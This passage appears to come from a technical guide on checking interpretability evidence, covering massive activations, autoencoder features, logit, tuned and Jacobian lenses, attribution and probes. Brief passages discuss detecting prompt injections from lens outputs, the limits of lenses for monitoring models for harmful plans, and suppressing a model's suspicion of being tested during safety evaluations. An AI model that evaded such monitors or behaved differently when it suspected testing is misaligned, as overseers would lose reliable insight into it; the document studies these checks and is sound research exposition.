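Setting the same number of median-sized values to zero did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their averages from 100 other texts (last row of the table) erases anything they could have recorded about the current text, yet the models performed as before. A value can therefore be indispensable to a model without carrying any information about the input that the model uses. An inspector who had run only the zeroing experiment would probably have missed this and concluded that the massive activations hold vital information about the text.

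The variation in these values is also misleading. The largest one in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so it typically varies between texts by hundreds of times the size of a median activation. Removing all of this variation had no measurable effect.

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the zeroing test on a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare. Setting the four largest activations to zero cut accuracy from 63 to 26 per cent, while setting four random ones to zero left it unchanged. Zeroing the largest ones also made the model much easier to disturb with small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. They argue that large activations keep the network's state away from the thresholds at which its units switch on or off. The random comparison shows that the damage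 depends on which four activations are zeroed. But it doesn't include replacing them with their average, so we can't tell whether the model needed a constant or needed information.

In *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, Tuomi (2026) tested what a constant might do by removing the part of the residual stream that lies along the whole stream's average direction in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. Most units in Phi-2's feed-forward blocks are inactive most of the time. Removing this part at layer 10 raised the share of strongly active units from about 1 per cent to nearly 10 per cent, while removing the same amount along a random direction added less than 0.2 percentage points. So this constant part of the stream normally suppresses the units' activity.

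Tuomi then kept the size of this component and changed only its direction. Moving it to a random direction activated almost as many units as deleting it. Moving it to the average direction from layer 18, which points nearly the same way, changed almost nothing. The units were therefore responding to the component's direction. This replacement test covers only Phi-2, but it is a reason not to assume that the average removed by standardisation has no function. Subtracting the average is still sensible when comparing the meanings of two vectors.

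### Massive activations and sinks can come apart

Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur at the same tokens, but this doesn't show that the size of the activation causes the attention. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two are connected in ordinary models. One or two early blocks add the huge values to the residual stream, and one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In between, each block normalises the stream before using it, dividing the vector by its length and applying a fixed scale.

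Suppose the vector at one token is (2,000, −1,500, 0.3), and only the 0.3 depends on which word the token is. Dividing the vector by its length, about 2,500, gives (0.8, −0.6, 0.0001). Almost no information about the word remains, so the next block receives nearly the same input from any token with the same two huge values. Attention heads can learn to use this fixed vector as a default target. Consistent with this, more than 98 per cent of vocabulary entries in the models tested produced massive activations when placed first in a text.

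Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether sinks depend on massive activations by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different kinds of normalisation. The standard model had a largest activation of 3,818 and scored 46 per cent on a measure of how common sinks are. Adding a second normalisation step after each block reduced the largest activation to 520, but the sink measure was still 45 per cent. Replacing normalisation with a function that limits each coordinate separately gave a largest activation of 153 and a sink measure of 61 per cent. Both modified models predicted text at least as well as the standard one. Sinks can therefore form without massive activations, although these help to create them in ordinary models.

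The size of the largest activation was also a bad guide to how well a model had learned. Turning off weight decay, a routine training penalty on large weights, raised the largest activation to 12,275 and made predictions slightly worse. Doubling the training text improved predictions and halved the largest activation to 1,848.

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, argues that massive activations serve a necessary function in models. Vemula built small language models with two streams, one for intermediate computation and one for the answer, and only the answer stream fed the unembedding. An outlier still appeared in the answer stream, which would not be expected if massive activations arose only because a single stream normally does both jobs. The outlier was smaller relative to the other dimensions than in a standard model, but more concentrated on the first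 token.

This is weaker evidence of need than Vemula suggests. The answer stream gets its contents from the working stream, and the outlier was in the same dimension in both, so the model may simply have copied it across. One of Vemula's comparison models also predicted text about as well as the rest, with a much weaker outlier and no concentration on the first token. Language models in general can probably do without massive activations, but an inspector has to explain one particular trained model, and LLaMA2 fails without them.

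### How massive activations distort features

A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a small number of active features. It multiplies each active feature's direction by that feature's strength, then adds the results and a constant vector. Because researchers give features readable labels, a list of the strongest or most important ones can look like a summary of what the model is thinking about.

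Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that massive activations can spoil such lists. Massive activations barely change from text to text, but they occur at only a few tokens, so they produce enormous variation across all the tokens in a collection. In the middle layers of the ten models Delisle and Tan studied, between 70 and 99.9 per cent of all variation lay along a single direction.

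An autoencoder is usually scored by the share of variation it reproduces, but a single dominant direction can make that score misleading. Suppose 99.9 per cent of the variation lies along one direction and the autoencoder reproduces that part perfectly. It could miss a third of the remaining variation and still score 99.97 per cent. Delisle and Tan found almost exactly this in Qwen-2.5-7B, where an autoencoder that reproduced 99.96 per cent of the variation missed 33 per cent of what lay outside the dominant direction.

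Rankings of features can mislead too, because the features ranked most important can be less reproducible than others. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero in the rebuilt vector. They then looked for the same features in a second autoencoder, trained from a different random starting point. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no match in the second autoencoder, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

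This happens because an autoencoder can build the same vector in many ways. It can produce (10, 0) from one feature pointing along (1, 0) with strength 10, or from two features pointing along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with strength 6.25, because their second coordinates cancel. If someone deletes one of the pair, the vector becomes (5, 3.75) or (5, −3.75), and the large stray value in the second coordinate may disrupt something unrelated. Delisle and Tan tested this in four models by removing only the part of each top feature that lies outside the dominant direction. That reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the damage. Much of a feature's apparent importance therefore came from how one autoencoder happened to divide up the vector, and an inspector who labelled the top 50 features would mostly have been describing arbitrary results of training.

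The proposed remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recurred in another run from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. The two Gemma-2 models barely had the problem, so an inspector should measure how much variation lies along one direction before assuming that a ranking is bad. Recurrence is only a minimum requirement, because a feature can appear in every run and still have a misleading label or no effect on the behaviour in question.

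### Strong activity and influence on the output

Even when a feature is reproducible, its strength measures how well the current activation matches it, not how it affects the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separated these two properties in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each feature, they listed the 20 vocabulary entries whose logits its direction should raise most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how far the list's highest-ranked entry rose in the model's predictions when they sharply increased the feature's strength after the neutral words "In my experience,".

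Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in layer 8 responded strongly to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was practically zero. Turning it up moderately did not bring the topic into the text, and turning it up much further made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up led the model to write fluently about a girl's hair. In general, input scores were high in the first half of the network and output scores were high in the last third.

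A feature with a low output score can still affect the model's output. The "primary" feature did so when it was strong enough, apparently by changing how the model interpreted the preceding word. Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, but they may well work through later layers without raising any of the 20 listed entries. However, a feature's strong activation on a concept does not show that the feature makes the model produce text about that concept.

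Selecting features by their effect improved steering. On a benchmark that scores steered text for the intended concept, fluency and instruction following, features with an output score of at least 0.1 reached 0.55 in one layer and 0.47 in another. The claimed two- to threefold improvement compares these results with the 0.19 and 0.14 that earlier researchers reported for autoencoder features. But Arad and colleagues got 0.29 and 0.39 when they reran the benchmark without selecting features, so selection multiplied the scores by only about 1.9 and 1.2.

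*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several steering methods and tasks, that choosing the features whose activity correlates most strongly with a behaviour does not give the best steering.

### Labels based on the strongest examples

Inspectors often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that this method can produce misleading labels for single neurons. Among Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described events. In a collection of novels, they described people taking out documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie. An inspector who saw only one of these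 collections would have confidently chosen a label that the other two contradicted.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then asked pairs of annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that most activated a neuron, and in only 14 per cent of randomly chosen sets. But they also found one in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions in BERT's activation space, so these patterns don't prove that the neurons are meaningful. On average, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections.

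This happens because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction will probably be neighbours and have something in common. Different datasets also occupy different regions, so the same direction picks out different groups of sentences in each. The pattern these sentences share is real, but it may describe only the part of the dataset that lies furthest along the direction.

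Some directions did carry more general information. In the novels, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation in 27 per cent of the word-neuron pairs examined. But the trend held in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages for only 7 per cent. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find cleaner directions than single neurons, so these figures may not apply to their features. Labels for those features carry the same risk, though, because strong examples from one collection cannot show what a feature responds to elsewhere.

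### What to compare a size with

An inspector should first compare a reading with the quantity's usual value. A reading of 2,600 for the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B is only 0.3 standard deviations above its average, so it hardly distinguishes the input from any other text. A reading of 3 in a dimension that averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3 is more than nine standard deviations above average. The smaller reading is a much better candidate for explaining what is special about the input, although only an intervention can show whether the model uses it.

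The inspector should therefore set the quantity to zero and, in a separate run, to its average, and compare the results.

| Result of setting it to zero | Result of setting it to its average | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| Little change | Little change | The model did not depend on the quantity in this test |
| Large change | Little change | The model depends on the value, but not on how it differs between inputs |
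| Large change | Large change | The differences between inputs may matter, so the inspector should test what information they carry |

The average has to come from comparable positions. In a text of 4,096 tokens, LLaMA2-7B's largest massive activation occurs at no more than two tokens. Averaging that dimension over all positions would give roughly 1 instead of 2,557, so inserting this average would be almost the same as setting the value to zero. For a value at the first token, the inspector should average over the first tokens of many texts.

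Each change should also be compared with another of the same size. If the inspector removes a long component, removing an equally long one in a random direction shows how much damage comes from the size of the disturbance alone. Tuomi's replacement test keeps the component's size but changes its direction, and is worth using to test a claim that the size itself matters.

For a feature, the inspector should collect strong and weak examples from several kinds of text, write a label that fits them all, and test it on texts not used to write it. It also helps to mix in examples from random directions without telling annotators which are which. If the claim is about behaviour, the inspector should also change the feature's strength and check how the model's answers change. A feature labelled "deception" that is very active while a model writes a sales pitch might be responding to the subject of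 dishonesty in the prompt. If turning it down leaves every false statement in place, its activity is not evidence that it caused them.

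## Checking a lens or any reading that turns activations into words

A lens turns an activation directly into a ranked list of words from the model's own vocabulary. Its output doesn't need a label that someone may get wrong, as a feature does, but the words depend on the lens's formula. Each kind of lens has its own, so two kinds can give different words for the same activation. If "Mars" tops the list in a middle layer, an inspector will naturally conclude that the model is thinking about Mars at that point, but another lens might rank a different word first.

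### The logit lens and its hidden assumption

The simplest formula is the logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). Starting from the state h at a middle layer, the model's final logits are

U · norm(h + F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ)

where U is the unembedding, norm is the rescaling step before it, and each F is what one of the remaining layers adds. The logit lens drops these additions and computes

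U · norm(h)

The result is a list of the words the model would rank highest if the remaining layers added nothing. This list describes the layer's contents well only if the layer already stores its information in the coordinates that the unembedding uses.

A network's middle layers need not represent words in the same coordinates that its unembedding reads. Suppose a model knows only two words, and its unembedding reads "cat" from the first coordinate of the residual stream and "dog" from the second. A middle layer stores "cat" as (0, 1), and a later layer swaps the coordinates, here by adding (1, −1). The final state is (1, 0), so the model outputs "cat", but the logit lens applied to the middle layer gives "dog". As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer, compute exactly what GPT-2 computes, and give meaningless results under the lens.

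We can expect real models to behave better than this for two reasons. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so the model can easily keep the same coordinates, and the training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. In the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, the lens gave mostly sensible words. After the text "GPT-3, an", it gave words such as "enormous" and "massive" at middle layers. At some of the earliest layers it gave nonsense, such as "Garland".

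Even in GPT-2, the lens missed information that the model had. One test text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma" and stopped just before the second "plasma". The model correctly predicted the word, but the lens ranked it low at that position until the last few layers. The model must have kept "plasma" somewhere to copy it, so a word's absence from the lens's list at one position is poor evidence that the model no longer has that information.

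Other model families gave worse results. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues applied the logit lens to a passage in GPT-Neo-2.7B and got nothing interpretable before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top word was often the input token in more than half of the layers. The lens was probably just picking up the vector that started the stream, but an inspector might conclude that the model was still processing that word.

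The lens can also favour certain words whatever the text is about. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over many texts and compared them with the average of the model's final probabilities. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits, where 0 means identical. For comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits. A word may therefore rise in the lens's ranking from layer to layer because this bias is fading, rather than because the model's prediction is changing.

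### Training a lens to match the output

Belrose and colleagues corrected the logit lens in two ways. Later layers may add roughly the same vector on every input, so the researchers put a constant vector b in place of the missing additions. The coordinates may also drift from layer to layer, so they multiply the state by a matrix A that translates it into the final layer's coordinates. The result is the tuned lens:

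U · norm(Ah + b)

Each layer has its own A and b. The researchers leave the model unchanged and train only A and b to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens, and it worked on the model families where the logit lens had failed.

Its training target creates a different problem, because the lens scores well for printing the model's final answer whether or not the layer has computed it. Suppose the state at some layer records only that the text is about the Eiffel Tower and needs the name of a city, and that later layers look up "Paris". In the training texts, such states usually come before "Paris", so A can learn to map them to "Paris". The lens will then do the lookup itself and print "Paris" at a layer where the model has not yet looked it up.

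Belrose and colleagues tested their lens causally. They searched for the directions in the activations that most affected the lens's output, then removed each one from the model's state by setting it to its average. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. This is good evidence that the lens reads parts of the state that the model uses, but it does not show that the model has already turned those parts into the word the lens prints. In the Paris example, removing the information about the Eiffel Tower would change both outputs, so the lens would pass the test despite being wrong about what the layer had computed.

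A lens may also be useful for purposes that don't depend on what its words mean, such as detecting prompt injections, which are messages that tell a model to ignore its instructions. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to record how the probabilities of the possible answers changed across the layers of Pythia-12B, and looked for unusual patterns. On five of nine tasks, this separated attacked prompts from normal ones perfectly or almost perfectly. But a standard method that measures how unusual a middle layer's activations are, without turning them into words, did at least as well as the lens on all but one task. So the detector's success is not evidence that the words describe the model's reasoning.

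### Two accounts of the same early layers

A researcher's conclusions about a model can depend on the choice of lens. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to study four models continuing Wikipedia passages. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the top words were among the ten most frequent tokens in the language, such as "the", compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80 per cent of these early words. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models begin with statistical guesses, because they have little information about the context at that stage, and then refine them.

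When Gupta and colleagues applied the logit lens to the same layers, they got nearly the opposite result, with most of the top words coming from outside the thousand most frequent tokens. They attribute this to the logit lens's known failure in early layers. They are probably right, but that doesn't show that the other lens is correct.

The researchers give three arguments that the frequent words come from the model. First, the tuned lens's average probability for each word matches the model's final average. Second, they trained the lens the same way at every layer, but the frequent words dominate only in early layers. Third, they reduced the influence of "the" on the training by a factor of 1,000 and retrained the lens, and "the" was still the second most common top word in early layers.

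The first two arguments do not establish whether the guesses are the model's or the lens's. A lens that can find little useful information in a state minimises its training error by outputting the general word frequencies, just as a person asked to predict a word without seeing the text would guess "the". Its average would then match the model's, and the frequent words would disappear in later layers, where the state is more informative. The retraining experiment is better evidence, although reducing the influence of a single word may not remove a general tendency towards frequent words.

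*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) compared the two lenses in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix A changed almost nothing, and without b the two lenses gave nearly identical outputs, so the tuned lens's better predictions there came from b alone. Because b is the same for every text, it cannot contain anything the model has worked out about a particular one. If this is also true of Pythia and Llama, the early guesses come largely from the lens.

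An inspector can look for this problem by applying the lens to an average activation from the same layer, or to one from an unrelated text. Words that still appear at the top are weak evidence about the text under study.

Gupta and colleagues have stronger evidence about the middle layers, because they also ran an experiment without a lens. They gave Pythia-6.9B a multiple-choice question with the options A to D, and overwrote its state with one from a run in which the model was classifying a film review as positive or negative. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. The switch came at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. This agreement held in three of the four models but not in Llama3-8B, and it does not show what happens in the first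 few layers.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues built a lens that measures which words the model would become more likely to produce if the state changed slightly. The calculation starts from the state h at one layer and position. A small change in any coordinate of h changes the coordinates of the final layer's state, both at that position and at every later one. The matrix that lists all these rates of change is called the Jacobian. The researchers computed it for 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each and averaged the results to get one matrix J per layer:

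J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here t is the position of the original state, t′ is the same position or any later one, and the average runs over all such pairs and all the texts. The lens then replaces the remaining layers with this single matrix:

U · norm(Jh)

If J changed nothing, this would be the logit lens. In the two-word example, the later layer swaps the coordinates, so J swaps them too. J turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), and the lens correctly prints "cat".

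The averaging matters because an activation can have an effect in one prompt that it doesn't have in most others. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a stronger "spider" signal should make "8" more likely. Across ordinary texts, the same signal is much more likely to promote the word "spider". Averaging is meant to keep the general effect and remove the prompt-specific one, so that the lens prints the concept in the state and not the answer that later layers will derive from it. The tuned lens lacks this safeguard because it learns which outputs tend to follow a state, including outputs the model has not yet computed.

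On one two-step question put to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens printed "color", then "Mars", then the answer, "red". The logit lens also printed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but printed fragments such as "vah" in lower ones. The tuned lens printed "red" from about 38 per cent of the way through the network and never ranked "Mars" first.

Gurnee and colleagues then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt should lead the model to compute a known intermediate concept that was neither in the prompt nor the next word of the output. The Jacobian lens found this concept more reliably than the other lenses in every set. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and larger for arithmetic, rhymes and prompts in other languages. The tuned lens came last. It recovered almost nothing in two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break, as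 expected of a lens trained to predict that token.

The Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word through most of the network, while the tuned lens was the best. An inspector who chose a lens by how often it matched the model's answer would therefore have picked the tuned lens, which was the worst at finding the intermediate steps.

Much of the new lens's advantage over the logit lens probably comes from counting effects on words at later positions. A version that counts only the effect on the word at the same position is just slightly better than the logit lens at finding intermediate concepts. This makes sense because a model often represents a concept several words before expressing it.

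### Swapping one concept for another

The Jacobian lens gives every word in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues used these directions to test whether the model computes with the concepts the lens prints. To swap "spider" for "ant", they measured how much of each direction the state contained and exchanged the two amounts. If a state contained 5 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the new state would contain 0.5 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". In general the new state is

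h + V(c′ − c)

where the columns of V are the two directions, c holds the two amounts, and c′ holds the same amounts in the opposite order. Everything else in the state stays as it was.

Making this swap at every position in the question about the animal that spins webs changed Sonnet 4.5's top answer from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant. Neither "spider" nor "ant" appears in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the matching new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the directions from the two older lenses worked less often in all three models.

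This is much better evidence than a swap that only changes which word the model says. When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport in another experiment, swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" made it answer "Rugby". But they had built each direction from its average effect on producing the corresponding word, so some success was almost guaranteed. In the spider experiment, the model had to use "ant" in a further step to reach "6".

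Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the "ant" direction contains a little of "6", which would mean the swap inserts the answer directly. They also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network. If the concept swap worked only by inserting an answer, both kinds should have taken effect at the same depth.

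A rhyming couplet gave a similar result. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" before the model wrote the second line, which ended "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "the morning light". The model also changed "coming" to "morning" to suit the new rhyme, which is hard to explain if the swap only made it more likely to say "light".

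To check whether other directions would work as well, the researchers found the direction for each intermediate concept without the lens. They averaged the activations from prompts that implied the concept and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They then split each result into a part built from at most 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers also held the concept's lens directions at their original values. The answers to these questions therefore depended mostly on the small part of the activation that the lens could read.

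A failed swap is harder to interpret because it can have more than one explanation. In a broader test, the researchers replaced countries, months, animals and number words in prompts that asked for different facts about them. The swap gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, which the lens had barely detected before the swap. The failures with number words could mean that the model handles small numbers by another route, or that it represents them along different directions from those the lens assigns to the words.

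### Words the model does not use, and concepts the lens does not show

A lens can pass a causal test for one behaviour and fail it for another, even on the same text. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never named the language, along with several tasks. They replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activations over the words of each task.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
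|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, after the insertion of a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the lens at similar rates whatever the task. An inspector who saw "Spanish" while the model continued a Spanish passage would have been right that the model represented the language, but wrong that this representation kept it writing in Spanish. The model evidently also had the information in another form.

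An inspector can also make the opposite error and conclude that a model isn't tracking something because the lens doesn't show it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet almost no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When asked for the length of a line in one passage, the model answered "46", and numbers did appear in the lens. The same swap changed this answer to "65".

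Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the concepts the lens can read support explicit answers and flexible reasoning, while more routine processing can bypass them. They cannot predict which tasks will bypass these concepts. This is a serious limitation for anyone monitoring a model for harmful plans, because a harmful behaviour that training has made routine might leave no words in the lens. The researchers therefore recommend the lens as one auditing tool among several and do not claim that monitoring it would be enough. They also removed words such as "fake" from models' states during safety tests, but it is open to dispute whether this changes the model's suspicions or mainly what it writes.

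The lens also cannot show "prompt injection" as a single concept, only "prompt" and "injection" separately, because it has one direction per vocabulary entry. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", the response of plants to day length, which a model may split into several tokens. If only "photo" appears in the list, the inspector cannot tell whether the concept relates to plants or pictures. The list also leaves out how concepts relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" would look the same whether the model represented the claim that the spider has eight legs as true or as false.

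In roughly the first third of the network, the words are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read it. Some lists in later layers also make no sense to human readers. Since J is an average over many texts, it can only approximate what the remaining layers do with any particular state. An inspector should therefore expect the lens to miss some concepts and print others that play no part in the computation. A surprising word is a good reason to run a swap on the behaviour in question, but other tests are still worth running when the word is absent.

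### Using a language model to describe an activation

Single words are restrictive, so some methods use a language model to turn an activation into phrases or sentences. Barez and colleagues describe two of them. One, Patchscopes, inserts the activation into a new prompt, and the inspector reads the model's continuation as a description of the activation. The prompt might be a series of repeated items, such as "cat → cat", followed by a placeholder whose state is overwritten with the activation. But the model has not learned to read activations in this setting, so the insertion may distort them or lose important information.

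LatentQA trains a separate copy of a model to answer questions about activations, such as how an assistant intends to respond to a user. Its answers can be fluent and detailed enough to persuade, but the trained copy may recover the original prompt from the activation and infer a plausible answer, as any reader of the prompt could. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found this kind of shortcut to be severe and widespread.

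Suppose a prompt instructs a model to sound triumphant, and the trained describer outputs that the model intends to sound triumphant. The describer may have detected that intention or guessed it from the instruction. To find out which, an inspector can give the same question to a language model that sees only the prompt. If that model answers equally well, the descriptions provide no evidence about the first model's internal state beyond the text it received. A more informative test uses pairs of models that behave differently on the same prompt, because a describer that only reconstructs the prompt could not tell them apart.

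### Crediting one component with a word

A lens normally reads the whole residual stream, but an inspector can apply the same idea to the output of a single attention head or feed-forward block. This is called direct logit attribution. If a component adds the vector c to the stream and u is the row of the unembedding for the word "Paris", the component's direct effect on the logit for "Paris" is

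u · c

with the final rescaling held at its value for that run. An inspector can then rank the components by how much each one seems to have pushed the model towards its answer.

The ranking can mislead because a later component may read the vector and write part of it back with the opposite sign, which researchers call erasure.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) give a simple example in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. An early component adds x to a logit, and a later one, which depends on the first, adds −0.7x. The early component's direct effect is x, but its total effect is only 0.3x. If x is 2, the inspector credits the early component with 2, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.6, because the later component's −1.4 disappears too. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, the push towards "Prize" is cancelled completely, so its direct effect is large but its total effect is zero.

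Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found erasure in GELU-4L, a small language model with four layers. They tracked how much of one first-layer head's output remained in the stream as later layers ran. If a is the stream and b is the head's output, the share that remains is

(a · b) / (b · b)

The share is 1 when the first head's output is fully present in the stream and 0 when none of it is. Across 300 samples of the training data, the typical share stayed close to 1 until the third layer's attention heads ran, then fell to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to the first head's output, and together they typically removed about 91 per cent of it.

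To test whether these six heads were responding to the first one, the researchers hid the first head's output from the part of each head that computes value vectors. The share that remained after the third layer's attention was then 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on the first head's output, and the opposite signs were not a coincidence. The components in between could still have used that output before it disappeared, and direct logit attribution would not have measured that use either.

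Janiak and colleagues then wrote prompts on which the attribution would be wrong. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". Direct logit attribution gave the first-layer head a positive contribution to "bottom" over "top". This contribution hardly changed when the researchers replaced the head's input with each of 300 unrelated texts. The head pushed towards "bottom" whatever its input, so its contribution could not explain why the model produced that word here. An inspector who saw only the attribution would probably have supposed that the head had recognised the contrast in the sentence. The same replacement greatly changed the contributions of four other heads that had scored highly on these prompts.

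The evidence shows that an attribution can be arithmetically correct and still credit a component whose output did not depend on the prompt. It does not show how often attribution goes wrong in large models, because it comes from one head in one very small model, and the researchers chose words that happened to match what the head usually writes.

Janiak and colleagues recommend measuring contributions across prompts with different correct answers, because a constant push towards one word then tends to average out. They also recommend activation patching, which measures the total effect because later components can react to the change. For the cupboard prompt, an inspector could replace the head's output with its output from a prompt where "top" is the right answer. If the model still scores "bottom" above "top" by the same margin, the head did not contribute to the choice between the two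 words in this comparison, unless later components compensated.

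## Checking a probe's accuracy

A lens can print only entries from the model's vocabulary, but a probe, a small classifier the inspector trains, can look for any property the inspector can label. A probe that is right 95 per cent of the time does not by itself establish that the model represents the property or acts on it, although inspectors often conclude both.

### How a probe gets its score

To train a probe, the inspector labels a set of inputs, for example as true or false statements, runs the model on each one, and saves the activation vector h at one layer and position. For a property with two values, the usual probe computes

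w · h + b

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and converts the result into a probability. If h is (2, −1), w is (1.5, 0.5) and b is −1, the result is 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, and leaves the model itself unchanged. The inspector then reports how often the probe is right on new inputs.

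This probe is linear, so it measures the activation along a single direction, w. Some inspectors instead use a small neural network, which can combine the activation's coordinates nonlinearly. Others skip the training and take w to be the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

A probe's accuracy means little until the inspector compares it with the score for always guessing the most common label. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) reports that linear probes trained on BERT reached 93.5 per cent accuracy for named entities, such as people and places, and 92.3 per cent for broad parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Always guessing the most common label would score 86.1 per cent for entities but only 31.8 per cent for parts of speech. The entity probe therefore eliminated about half of the errors that guessing would make, and the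 part-of-speech probe almost nine tenths.

A probe can score far above this baseline for the wrong reason. It may have learned the task from its training labels, detected another property that correlates with the labels, or found information that the model does not use.

### A probe that learns the task itself

If activations identify each word, a powerful probe can memorise that "the" is a determiner and "dog" is a noun. It would then label most words correctly even if the model had no representation of grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise in this way. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 used in the real task, and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict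 them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, an older recurrent language model.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
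| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's, because the large network also learned nearly 93 per cent of the meaningless tags. An inspector who looked only at accuracy would still choose the large network, which scores 0.1 points higher. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points and raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Dropout, a common remedy that switches off random units during training, did not reliably help.

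The large network also made different mistakes. It tended to tag "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, although the word is part of a singular name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network detected signs of a plural and of a name separately, then combined them itself. A linear probe is less able to do this and made the mistake less often.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 per cent against 96.6), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). One explanation is that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so a probe there can rely more on memorising. Hewitt and Liang also probed a null model, an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe scored 96.3 per cent on it, with a selectivity of 20.6, even though the network had learned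 nothing about context.

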